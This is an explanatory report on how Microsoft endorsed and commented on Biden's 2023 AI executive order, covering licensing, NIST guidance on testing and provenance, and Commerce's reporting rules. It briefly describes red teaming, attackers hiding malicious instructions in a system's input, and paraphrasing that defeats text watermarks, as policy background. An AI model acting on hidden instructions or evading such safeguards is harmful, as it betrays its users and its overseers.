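# Microsoft and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, from endorsement to revocation

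## What the 2023 order required and why Microsoft praised it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence, on 30 October 2023. It set US federal policy on AI until 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked it through one clause of a longer order, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It has legal force only where it rests on powers the president already holds, and a later president can withdraw it without asking Congress.

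Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, and by 2023 it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Its vice chair and president, Brad Smith, welcomed the order on the day Biden signed it. Smith had spent the previous five months asking for federal rules on AI, some of them much stricter than anything in the order.

### What the order required

The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register under the title *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Much of it deals with immigration, workers, civil rights and privacy. Five parts bore directly on Microsoft's business.

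Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards body, 270 days to write guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely. One was to cover generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) as a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023. Another was to set out procedures for red teaming, or probing a system as an adversary would to find harmful behaviour or weaknesses.

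The second part was compulsory. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that presidents have used to direct industry in emergencies, and told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. A developer had to report its current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), how it protected them, and what its red teams had found.

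Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and capacity. At its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, though real clusters run below their maximum and would take longer.

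Biden based the requirements for cloud companies on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. The Commerce Department was to propose rules for sellers of infrastructure as a service, meaning rented servers, storage and networking of the kind Microsoft sells through Azure. A provider would have to report any foreign customer who used its machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers would have to pass on the same information and verify their own customers' identities, including payment details and internet addresses.

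The order required only study and guidance on AI-made content. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on ways of labelling such content and tracing its origin, and then had to write guidance. The order provided for labels only on the government's own publications, and this part of the order placed no duty on private companies.

The last part covered the government's own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend and operate, was to set minimum safeguards for agency AI that affected people's rights or safety. The same section made AI easier to sell to the government. It discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright, and it told the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to prioritize chat interfaces and code-generation tools in security approvals. Microsoft already offered Bing Chat and GitHub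 Copilot, one product of each kind.

### What Microsoft had asked for

Smith presented Microsoft's programme in a Washington speech on 25 May 2023, alongside its policy paper *Governing AI* (2023). The most ambitious proposal was a licensing system for "highly capable" models, run by a new government agency. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress for a licensing system the week before, and Microsoft endorsed the call. A developer would notify the agency before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have people inside and outside the company test it before release. The data centres that ran such models would also need licences.

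Microsoft also wanted the law to require "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and city traffic. It compared them to the elevator brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854 by cutting the cable of his own elevator. Under its proposal, the government would define which systems were risky enough to need brakes, developers would build in a way to disengage those systems, and operators would test it regularly. Low-risk systems in the same industries, such as employee productivity tools, would be exempt.

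Another set of duties was based on the "know your customer" rules in banking, which require banks to verify who their clients are. Microsoft extended the idea, proposing that developers should know the cloud their models run on, companies should know the customers who use powerful models for sensitive purposes, and the public should know, through labels, which content an AI had made.

Most of this called for legislation, but Microsoft's request to the president was narrower. The paper suggested that an executive order could spread the AI Risk Management Framework through federal purchasing. If an AI system would be used in decisions that affect people's rights or access to services, agencies would buy it only from suppliers who had attested to a minimum level of compliance. NIST would open a programme office to set that minimum and help agencies apply the framework.

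In a document dated 19 July 2023, Microsoft (2023) repeated these steps almost word for word in a list of fourteen voluntary commitments to the White House. It promised to implement the framework and to attest to this in customer contracts. It also restated its support for licensing and for a public national registry of high-risk AI systems, another idea from the May paper.

In September, Smith (2023) backed a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included licensing under an independent oversight body. In the same written testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, he asked Congress for the safety brakes and for the purchasing rules, which had been the one request addressed to the president.

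The table sets the main requests against the order, with its section numbers.

| Microsoft's request | What the order contains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for developers of the most capable models | Reports to the government, with no permission needed (4.2) | Absent |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Reports on current and planned training (4.2) | Granted |
| A new agency to run the licensing | A White House council to coordinate existing agencies (12) | Absent |
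| Safety brakes for critical infrastructure | Risk assessments and steps towards mandatory guidelines (4.3) | Absent |
| Licensed data centres ("know your cloud") | Reports on the largest computing clusters (4.2) | Absent |
| "Know your customer" | Proposed rules covering foreign customers only (4.2) | Partly granted |
| Labels on AI-made content | Study, guidance, and labels for government content (4.5) | Partly granted |
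| Suppliers attest that they follow the NIST framework | Safeguards for purchased AI; advice on independent checks of vendors' claims (10.1) | Absent |
| A NIST programme office | Guidelines and tools from NIST (10.1) | Absent |
| Agencies apply the framework to their own AI | Minimum safeguards drawn partly from it (10.1) | Partly granted |
| Training for officials who buy AI | Training in every agency, including for procurement staff (10.2) | Granted |

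The entry on safety brakes is the most debatable. The order directed agencies to take steps towards making safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure. A shut-off requirement could have resulted, but the order itself did not include one. The registry would count as partly granted, since agencies had to publish their own uses of AI but private systems were not listed.

Four of the six missing measures are easy to explain. A licensing agency, licensed data centres and compulsory brakes would all have needed a statute. Biden acknowledged the general limit at the signing, saying "We need Congress to act," according to the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023). Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order, sparking agency work* (2023) also reported that legislation "with teeth" was up to Congress.

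The other two absences, supplier attestation and the NIST office, are more surprising because Microsoft had designed those steps for an executive order and Biden could have included both. Instead of relying on attestation, the order told OMB to advise agencies on independently evaluating vendors' claims about their products, which is a tougher test than a vendor's own word.

The design of the reporting duty was close to what Microsoft had proposed. The company had argued that a threshold based on capabilities would last longest, but that government should start with computing power because it was easier to measure. The order combined the two, defining the models it covered by their dangerous capabilities and setting an interim computing threshold. Microsoft had also suggested that cloud operators report computing use large enough to indicate a possible major training run, and the order included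 a version of this for foreign customers. Officials may not have taken these ideas from Microsoft, since OpenAI and others were making similar proposals.

### Smith's statement

The White House (2023) published Smith's three-sentence reaction the day after the signing, in a collection of supportive comments. Smith called the order "another critical step forward in the governance of AI technology". He said it built on the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House in July and complemented the Hiroshima Process, through which the G7 group of large democracies had just agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers. He ended by discussing the government as a customer, saying that AI could cut its costs and improve its services and that Microsoft looked forward to working with officials on it.

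Smith did not mention the mandatory reports. The omission was probably his own, because Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order* printed the same three points from him as the White House page. The White House evidently did trim the response from the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby. Its page carries only the Chamber's praise, while the Fox Business article also reports its complaints about short deadlines and its warning that the Federal Trade Commission should not treat the order as a licence to do as it pleased.

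Smith's omission of the reports matters because they were the main new requirement for a company like Microsoft. Fortune (2023) noted that day that the companies had volunteered in July to share safety information, whereas the law would now oblige the most powerful of them to do so. Smith passed over that change by presenting the order as a continuation of the commitments. His silence should not be read as hidden opposition, because Microsoft had publicly called for advance notice of training runs and for licences as well, and a short social media post leaves little room to discuss section 4.2.

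The duty was also lighter than Biden made it sound. He said at the signing that companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems safe "before allowing them to be used", but the order gave no official the power to hold back a model, however badly it did in testing. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the reporting requirements, summarized the rule in *On the Executive Order* as "do whatever you want as long as you tell us". This was a light burden for Microsoft, which had offered to accept licensing, and the order also made it easier for agencies to buy what the company sold. These two facts probably explain Smith's warmth better than his statement does, though he never gave them as his reasons.

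Google was less enthusiastic than Microsoft. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and its parent company Alphabet, said they were "reviewing" the order and were confident that their existing practices would "align with its principles", but he did not give an opinion of the order itself. In the longer version of his statement that Fox Business printed, he also looked forward to better government services. Google and Microsoft therefore shared that commercial hope but differed in how far they would endorse the policy. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, was closer to Smith, and in BigDATAwire (2023) he welcomed the order for its message that the government's own AI would be responsible.

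### The charge that Microsoft wanted rules to suit itself

Some critics thought the industry's enthusiasm was the problem. Large companies can afford lawyers, testers and compliance staff, so a rule that costs them little may keep a smaller rival out of the market. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The technology analyst Ben Thompson made this accusation in Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*. In a passage that Aussienomics' *The real doomsday scenario* quotes, he saw behind the order "some of the most cynical attempts at regulatory capture" in the history of the technology industry. He also argued that the government was trying to plan for a future it could not know.

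Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows business, harshly criticised the order in Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. He described it as a pile of requests from "interested constituencies", shaped around whatever could restrain AI without a new law. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, praised the order's attention to labour, civil rights and competition but worried about what would come next. "Industry cannot be left to lead the conversation," she said in a comment reproduced in the institute's *Biden signs executive order to oversee and invest in AI*.

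IBM had made the most specific case against Microsoft's programme. CNN reported that on the day of Smith's May speech, IBM argued in an opinion article that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own fields because they understood those industries and how AI might change them. A new AI agency would have to learn what a health regulator, for example, already knows about dangerous medical devices. IBM also opposed licences, warning in an article carried by IT-Online that they would hurt open innovation and risk "creating a form of regulatory capture". According to the Daily Tribune (2025), it was still urging governments to reject them in April 2025. IBM also sells AI, so it had a commercial interest in the rules, as Microsoft did.

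Microsoft answered some of these objections. It agreed with IBM that for most uses of AI, existing regulators should enforce existing law with more expert staff. A bank that discriminates with an algorithm, for example, already breaks the law. The new agency Microsoft proposed would deal only with the few models at the frontier, whose abilities even their developers could not fully predict. Microsoft wrote that such matters should not rest on companies' "good judgment and self-restraint alone". It said it did not want to regulate the "rich ecosystem" of ordinary models. Data-centre licences would not be limited to giant cloud companies, and a developer could build its own data centre and have it licensed. Smith conceded in his testimony that the effect of licensing on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, needed serious thought.

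These replies address who would fall under the rules but include little about the cost of compliance. A start-up aiming for the frontier would have had to rent from a licensed data centre or pay to qualify its own, and Microsoft was one of the few companies already running data centres on that scale. The purchasing proposal also tended to favour Microsoft. The company had helped to develop the NIST framework and described its internal standard as "closely aligned" with it, so it could have signed the attestation sooner than most competitors. It did, however, suggest that the NIST office help smaller suppliers.

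The charge therefore has some force against Microsoft's proposals, but much less against the order. Biden left out the licences, the licensed data centres and the supplier attestation, the requests most likely to favour established companies. In 2023 the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was high enough to spare small developers and target OpenAI, Google and a handful of others, though it would have covered smaller developers as computing grew cheaper. The order also told agencies to watch for dominant firms using their control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data against competitors, a risk that a company in Microsoft's position could pose. No presidential order has revived licensing since. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that Trump's 2026 order on AI disclaims any authority for "mandatory governmental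 licensing".

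## What Microsoft advised NIST to do under the order

NIST (2023) began its work under the order by requesting advice, on 21 December 2023, about its tasks in sections 4.1 (safety guidelines, testing and red teaming), 4.5 (AI-made content) and 11 (international standards). It set a limit of 25 pages and a deadline of 2 February 2024, and said it wanted specific suggestions more than general statements. NIST later listed about 240 responses, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Microsoft filed its own response, as did two trade associations it belongs to, BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI).

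Microsoft (2024) submitted its answer on the last day and used all 25 pages allowed. In a covering letter signed by Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, the company made three main recommendations. First, NIST should write more detailed guidance and explain how practices such as red teaming and measurement fit together. Second, it should identify the largest gaps and decide which to close itself and which to help others close. Third, it should steer companies, civil society, the US government and other countries towards the same practices.

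The submission was much more technical than Smith's speeches and did not raise licences, which NIST had not asked about. In it, Microsoft recalled its 2023 promise to adopt the AI Risk Management Framework, described how it applied the framework to its own products, and made 27 numbered recommendations, 13 of them on red teaming.

NIST (2024) released four draft documents for comment in the spring and said that the responses to its request had informed three of them. Two of those three are the most useful to compare with Microsoft's advice. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), published in July, is a companion on generative AI to the 2023 framework with the same main title. It is known as AI 600-1 or the generative AI profile. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) surveys ways to label and detect AI-made material. Baker McKenzie's *United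 States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report* dates the survey's release to 20 November. Both NIST documents are voluntary. They agree with Microsoft on many points, but NIST had some 240 responses and a public working group to draw on, so the agreement does not show that Microsoft persuaded it.

### Tests that nobody had validated

Microsoft's most important claim was that there was no widely recognised scientific method for showing that an AI benchmark (a standard set of test questions) was valid, meaning that it measured what it was supposed to measure. Developers and governments were already using benchmarks to judge what AI could do and how safe it was. Test questions leak into training data, so a model can score well on material it has already seen. Results can also shift when a developer updates the model or a tester words the prompt differently.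 Microsoft argued that, until the science improved, people should rely on the scores only as far as the evidence for them allowed. It often preferred metrics it had built for a single product, such as those that checked Bing Chat for harmful content and for claims its sources did not support.

Another problem was that most benchmarks tested models, whereas people use systems, which combine a model with data, filters and an interface. Microsoft gave the example of one system that summarises tables of sales data and another that summarises emails. They share some risks, such as an attacker hiding malicious instructions in the input, but no single input would make sense to both. A tester who fed emails to the sales system would mostly get error messages and learn nothing about its safety. Microsoft therefore found it hard to imagine a single standard set of tests.

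The right result also depends on how the system is used. A system that answers questions should keep to its sources, while one that helps a novelist should be free to invent. A hospital might want perfect transcription from an AI system but could still benefit from one that makes fewer mistakes than its staff.

Microsoft asked NIST for four things in response:

- an ontology, or map of the different kinds of test, with shared definitions of the main terms;
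- criteria for a good test, starting with validity, and a guide to common mistakes;
- guidance for the people who build tests and keep them up to date;
- a catalogue of the abilities and risks the government most wanted to measure, the projects working on them, and the tests that met NIST's criteria for use by federal agencies.

Microsoft also wanted NIST to agree on criteria with other countries' AI safety institutes, so that a test accepted in one country would also be accepted in another.

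NIST agreed with Microsoft about the problem, writing in the generative AI profile that existing tests before release "may be inadequate" or may not match the conditions in which people use a system. It gave the example of professional licensing exams designed for humans, which an AI system can pass without being reliable in that profession. NIST built the profile around twelve risks and a long list of suggested actions for managing them, but did not supply the catalogue of tests. A catalogue would have been hard to finish within the order's 270-day deadline because, by Microsoft's own account, few tests yet qualified for it.

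The claim about validity was therefore sound, but it was also convenient for a company that expected regulation. A regulator has weak grounds for holding back a model that fails a test if nobody can show that the test is valid. The claim also fits poorly with Microsoft's licensing proposal of May 2023, because the licensing agency would have needed the validated tests that Microsoft now said were missing. But Microsoft did not use this gap to argue for delay, and most of its advice on measurement was about how to close it.

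### Red teaming for some systems and not others

Microsoft supported red teaming but warned NIST against treating it as "a panacea or as a universal requirement".

Microsoft argued that red teaming is good at discovering new problems, particularly in new systems for which no measurements exist. It does not show how often a problem occurs, so developers also need systematic measurement, and they need monitoring after the exercise ends. In Microsoft's scheme, developers use red teaming early to identify risks, then use other methods to measure and reduce them.

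NIST had asked whether small organisations could afford red teaming. Microsoft estimated that a typical exercise led by outside experts cost between $25,000 and $75,000 in early 2024, but gave no source for the range. That is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but a business with ten modest AI tools would pay between $250,000 and $750,000 for one exercise on each. Microsoft added that there were too few qualified people to meet unlimited demand.

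Microsoft proposed that each organisation set risk-based criteria for when it must use a red team. A company with a low-risk product built on a frontier model that others had already tested heavily might accept the remaining risk. A company with a high-risk product might order an open-ended exercise. Microsoft said it required red teaming of its own high-risk systems by an internal team independent of the developers, which usually meant the team reported to a different executive. It borrowed the idea of an independent team from the way banks check their financial models.

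This fits what Microsoft had asked for in 2023, because frontier models were among its priorities for red teaming and its licensing plan covered only the most capable ones. The weakness is that each company would have written its own criteria, with NIST offering only examples, and a careless company could set them so that almost nothing qualified.

Microsoft said that companies could not red team AI systems for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks alone. Few people understand these weapons in the necessary detail, much of their knowledge is restricted, and few of them know how to red team an AI system. Microsoft did not want to depend on finding "unicorns" with both kinds of expertise and the right clearance, or to approach every specialised agency separately. It asked for lead agencies to coordinate the work, while accepting that NIST could not give orders to other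 agencies. Some of this cooperation came later through the government's model-testing agreements with AI companies in 2024 and 2026.

To test whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material, a tester may have to create some, which is a crime. Microsoft asked policymakers to consider a safe harbour, a limited legal protection for companies doing this testing, and suggested that specialists who already had legal permission might do some of it.

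The generative AI profile fits most of this advice. NIST treated red teaming as one way to gather feedback, alongside focus groups and field tests, and like Microsoft it recommended teams with varied backgrounds. But it gave ordinary users a larger role. NIST described exercises in which large groups of the public try to provoke harmful behaviour, sometimes with experts refining their prompts, while Microsoft thought testing by non-experts was suitable mainly for systems that were not high risk. NIST also noted that AI could do some red teaming more cheaply than people, which would eventually weaken the argument about cost.

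### Signed provenance data and watermarks

Microsoft discussed two main ways of telling people that AI had made or altered what they were looking at.

Provenance data is a record attached to a file. When a program generates an image, it can note which tool made the image, when, and what edits followed. It then uses a secret digital key to compute a signature from the image and the record. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the image or the record has changed since signing. Microsoft compared this to a shipping container with a tamper-evident seal and a list of its contents.

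A watermark is a change to the content itself. A program might alter an image's pixels or a recording's sound too slightly for people to notice, in a pattern that a detector looks for. The main advantage is that a good watermark may survive copying, whereas a screenshot of an image leaves the attached record behind. The main disadvantage is that detectors make mistakes. It is also hard to decide who should have the detector. Forgers can use a public detector to practise evading detection, but if only the developer has it, the public has to trust the developer's answer, and social media companies would need a separate detector for every developer's watermark.

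Microsoft preferred provenance data, particularly the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which it had founded in 2021 with Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel and Truepic. It argued that the specification is open, so any company can build it into a camera, an editing program or a website, and that creators can leave out personal details. It added that a signature shows whether a file really came from, say, a particular newspaper, and that the record can hold a full history of edits. Microsoft also called C2PA the only provenance standard that was commercially viable at the time. The company had a stake in this judgement because it had already built the standard into its image generator and into a service for political campaigns. Still, it told NIST that C2PA was not the only solution and that watermarks were a useful complement.

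Microsoft acknowledged that provenance records have weaknesses. An adversary can replace the record on an AI-made image so that the image passes for a photograph. The method works poorly for text, which people copy between programs without a file to carry the record. A valid record shows where content came from but not whether it is true, and many viewers may not understand the difference. The records don't help much unless both the companies that make content and those that display it take part.

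Given these admissions, two of Microsoft's other statements look too strong. It wrote that checking a C2PA record involves no false positives or false negatives. This is correct if the check is only whether the signature matches the file. But most viewers want to know whether AI made the image, and the check can't show that if an AI image is missing its record. Microsoft also wrote that the credentials of trusted signers "cannot be forged". NIST was more cautious in its November report. Attackers occasionally break into the organisations that vouch for signers' identities, and can then issue valid certificates under false names. Thieves may also extract the secret keys stored in cameras. Even a genuine signature proves only that the signer vouched for the record, which may be wrong.

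NIST also said that the main evaluation of C2PA so far was the coalition's own assessment of possible harms. It suggested further analysis and red teaming, and mentioned that some outside experts had concerns about the standard's security and complexity. NIST's account is the better guide to the reliability of signatures.

NIST also found weaknesses in watermarks, citing research in which another AI model repeatedly paraphrased watermarked texts of about 225 words and reduced the detection rate to 20%. Watermarks in longer texts were more likely to survive ordinary paraphrasing. NIST concluded that no single technique was a complete solution, and it agreed with most of what Microsoft had said about where more work was needed.

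| Microsoft's suggestion | NIST's 2024 documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Study combinations of labelling methods | Describe pairing a durable watermark with signed data | Agreement |
| Look for a watermark that the public can check without weakening its security | List this as a subject for research | Agreement |
| Find better ways of marking AI-made text | Call text harder to watermark than images and propose further research | Agreement |
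| Study how people understand and trust labels | Recommend evaluating how people react to them | Agreement |
| Consider replacing the vague term "deepfake" | Use "synthetic content" in the report's title, but "deepfake" in the profile | Partial agreement |

### Standards and the warning about winners

The last part of the submission covered section 11 of the order, which called for a plan to promote AI standards abroad. Microsoft advised NIST to take part in international standards bodies, to use their standards instead of writing national ones where possible, and to respect industry groups and open-source projects as well as formal organisations. Microsoft also said that the government should avoid picking "winners and losers" among standards, or appearing to, and that standards should help competing products work together without making them all the same.

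The advice served Microsoft's interests, because a single international standard is cheaper than many national ones for a company that sells in most countries. It is also a common position in American standards policy, which relies heavily on private bodies.

Microsoft's warning against picking winners is harder to reconcile with its enthusiasm for C2PA, which it praised in the same pages as a good example of consensus work. There is no direct contradiction, because Microsoft did not ask NIST to require C2PA. But a favourable mention from NIST would have been valuable to the standard's founders, including Microsoft, and the proposed catalogue of tests would have required NIST to choose among competing products, although by published criteria. NIST ultimately treated C2PA with the neutrality Microsoft had recommended, describing it alongside several other formats and stating that naming a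 product or organisation did not imply endorsement.

Microsoft also recommended standards that let an outside assessor check how an organisation manages AI, naming ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. This was a stricter check than the supplier attestation it had proposed in May 2023. But such an assessor examines a company's procedures, and a company with good procedures can still release an unsafe model.

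### The consortium and a permanent AI Safety Institute

Much of Microsoft's advice assumed that NIST would work with others. The company wanted the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), then about to start, to share red-teaming methods, bring in child-safety organisations and measure how well watermarks survive tampering. It did not think all of the consortium's work should lead to a formal standard.

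NIST announced the consortium on 8 February 2024, six days after Microsoft's filing. NIST placed AISIC under the US AI Safety Institute, its new body for testing advanced AI, and assigned it work on the order's priorities, including red teaming, capability tests and watermarking. Insurance Journal (2024) named Microsoft among the more than 200 members, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple. Microsoft and most of its large competitors were therefore members from the beginning, and the announcement gave no company a special role.

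The institute was fragile because no statute had established it. On 21 October 2024, ITI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress, asking them to give the institute a legal basis before the end of the year (ITI and ARI, 2024). Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub each signed the letter. The coalition included more than 60 organisations, according to ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. They ranged from Meta and Palantir to groups that campaign for stricter control of AI, such as Encode Justice.

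The signatories pointed to the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House, both of which had passed committee. They wanted a final law that would fund an institute to do research and test AI systems before release. They argued mainly that other countries were setting up their own institutes, that the United States might otherwise let them write the rules, and that NIST's work needed certainty.

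Microsoft therefore backed a permanent institute, including one that would test models before public release. But it did so by signing a joint letter in the coalition's wording, which is a smaller commitment than the detailed programme Smith had presented in 2023. The signatories also requested less than Smith had. They did not ask for the institute to have power to license a model or block its release, which is probably one reason so many companies could sign. Congress adjourned without passing either bill, so the institute entered 2025 without a statute of its own.

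## Microsoft and the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rules

NIST's guidance was voluntary, but the 2023 order also required the Commerce Department to draft binding rules. Commerce proposed two in 2024, one for cloud companies and one for developers of the largest models and owners of the computers used to train them. Microsoft asked Commerce to cut large parts of the cloud rule, although Smith had called for know-your-customer duties a year earlier.

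### The cloud rule and its two legal sources

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, explained the cloud rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January. BIS was worried about foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them for spying or theft, and then quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are, so investigators may be unable to identify the hackers.

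The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) summarised the two main duties as running a programme to verify the identity of foreign customers and submitting the reports on foreign AI training that the 2023 order had called for.

The duty to verify identities went far beyond AI. Unless its provider obtained an exemption, a foreign bakery renting one small server for its website would have had its identity checked, as would a laboratory renting thousands of chips.

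That duty came from Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. According to Nextgov's *Commerce Seeks Comment to Implement Trump Cybersecurity Order on Logging Foreign Actors* (2021), Biden soon reversed many of Trump's last orders but kept this one after several large cyberattacks. The 2024 proposal combined Trump's instructions with Biden's.

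| Proposed duty or power | Order behind it |
|---|---|
| Providers verify the identity of their foreign customers | 13984 (Trump, 2021) |
| Commerce can restrict accounts linked to malicious foreign users or to countries where many of them operate | 13984 (Trump, 2021) |
| Providers report foreign training of large AI models | 14110 (Biden, 2023) |
| Foreign resellers verify their own customers and report AI training | 14110 (Biden, 2023) |

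Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the 2023 order. The revocation removed the basis for the AI reports and the reseller duties but left Trump's own order in place, so Commerce could still have gone ahead with the identity checks.

### What Microsoft and its trade associations asked for

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024 with 522 submissions, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Microsoft filed on the last day. It asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to Friedman's *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (2024). The company wanted a narrower rule, under which providers would collect only the data with the greatest potential value.

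Microsoft had raised similar doubts in 2021, when Commerce first asked how it should carry out Trump's order. Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for 'risk-based approach' to prevent abuse* quotes the company as "concerned" about relying on cloud providers to verify national identity, given how sophisticated attackers were. Microsoft and Google argued that their existing measures against abuse met the government's aims.

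The trade associations went into more detail, though their comments are not Microsoft's own. BSA (2024), which lists Microsoft as a member, pointed out that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, Americans included. Staff would have to examine documents in many languages and search for the owners of each business, while foreign competitors would not. BSA asked Commerce to let customers use their accounts during the checks and to cut the record-keeping period from two years to 90 days. It also asked Commerce to drop a requirement to record where a customer would use the service, because one customer may connect from dozens of places at once.

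BSA was more favourable to the AI reports, at least in principle. It wrote that know-your-customer requirements "can play an important role" if they targeted the most capable models. It wanted a separate rule for them, with a clear threshold such as the order's 10^26 operations, because Commerce's definition of a large AI model referred to unspecified "technical parameters of concern". BSA admitted that a computing threshold would miss powerful small models and catch some large computing jobs unrelated to AI.

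But BSA also wanted customers, rather than cloud providers, to do the reporting. It argued that providers often lack the information, and that handing it over might violate the Stored Communications Act, which limits what they can disclose about customers without legal process. BSA's proposal would have made reporting depend on customers' honesty, and a foreign customer planning a cyberattack is unlikely to report itself.

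In a joint letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), eleven associations asked Commerce to rethink the identity checks, handle the AI reports separately and consider limiting those reports to "countries of concern", so that allies would not lose trust in American cloud companies. Microsoft belonged to at least one of the signatories, ITI. The associations preferred to expand the proposal's exemption from the identity checks for providers with good programmes for detecting and stopping abuse.

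The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), another signatory, objected in its own comment that the checks depend on attackers telling the truth about who they are, and that attackers can easily lie.

### Whether Microsoft had changed its mind

The gap between Smith's campaign and Microsoft's filing has two possible explanations. Microsoft may have supported know-your-customer rules in speeches but retreated once Commerce drafted an actual rule. Or it may have always wanted a narrower duty than the one Commerce proposed.

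The second explanation fits the dates better. Microsoft was already sceptical of identity checks in 2021, well before Smith's speech, so the details of the 2024 proposal cannot have caused its initial scepticism.

Further evidence came in September 2023, four months after the speech, from the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of company executives that advises the White House. Its report, *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), found that the identity checks in Trump's order would be unlikely to reduce such abuse. The most dangerous attackers, such as those working for foreign governments, could pass as Americans by using American internet addresses and phone numbers, or could break into someone else's account. Others might buy stolen identities or move to a cloud company abroad. People who briefed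 the committee also feared that European customers would see the checks as surveillance and that Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei would gain business.

Scott Charney, Microsoft's vice president for security policy, chaired the committee. Security Magazine's *President Biden appoints Scott Charney as Chair of NSTAC* (2023) reported his appointment. The minutes in NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023) show that Charney moved to approve the report on 26 September and that the members agreed unanimously. Another Microsoft employee sat on the subcommittee that wrote the report, and five more gave briefings.

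Executives from Amazon and Broadcom led the subcommittee, and a chair normally moves such votes, so the report was not a Microsoft document. Still, a senior Microsoft executive put his name to strong doubts about identity checks while the company was campaigning for know-your-customer rules on AI.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different things. In 2023 Microsoft wanted companies to know who was using powerful models for sensitive purposes, and it suggested that cloud operators report computing use large enough to indicate a major training run. Neither idea requires checking the identity of every small server's owner. Microsoft's proposals were fairly close to the AI half of Commerce's rule, but not to the identity half.

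Some of the criticism is still valid. Smith promoted the idea by comparing it to banking, where checks apply to ordinary customers as well as suspicious ones, so his audience could reasonably have expected something broad. NSTAC doubted that comparison and found no data to support it. Microsoft's position would be harder to defend if it also shared BSA's wish to move the AI reports from cloud providers to their customers, because that would contradict its own 2023 proposal, but BSA's comment alone does not show that it did.

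The doubts about identity checks were reasonable but unproven. Several of NSTAC's sources worked for companies that would have paid for the checks, and some government officials told the committee that the checks would make threats easier to monitor. One official admitted having no data on whether the checks would be useful. The committee also received no rigorous study comparing the possible policies, so it based its finding largely on expert opinion.

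### Quarterly reports on models and clusters

On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it believed were developing the most powerful models. Its second proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, would have made that one-time survey a regular requirement.

An American company or individual would have had to notify BIS every quarter of either of these activities, including any planned for the next six months:

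- training an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The networking condition was presumably meant to identify machines connected well enough to work together on one model. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

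After a company notified BIS, BIS would send it questions about the model's training, the security of its weights and the results of red teaming, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with something to report in one quarter would also have to write to BIS in each of the next seven, even if only to confirm that nothing new had happened.

BIS justified the proposed rules under the Defense Production Act by arguing that American weapons makers and cybersecurity companies would come to depend on such models. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies were building them, whether they were reliable, and what an enemy might do with similar ones. Companies' answers would be confidential. Neither the order nor the proposal let BIS stop a training run or block a release.

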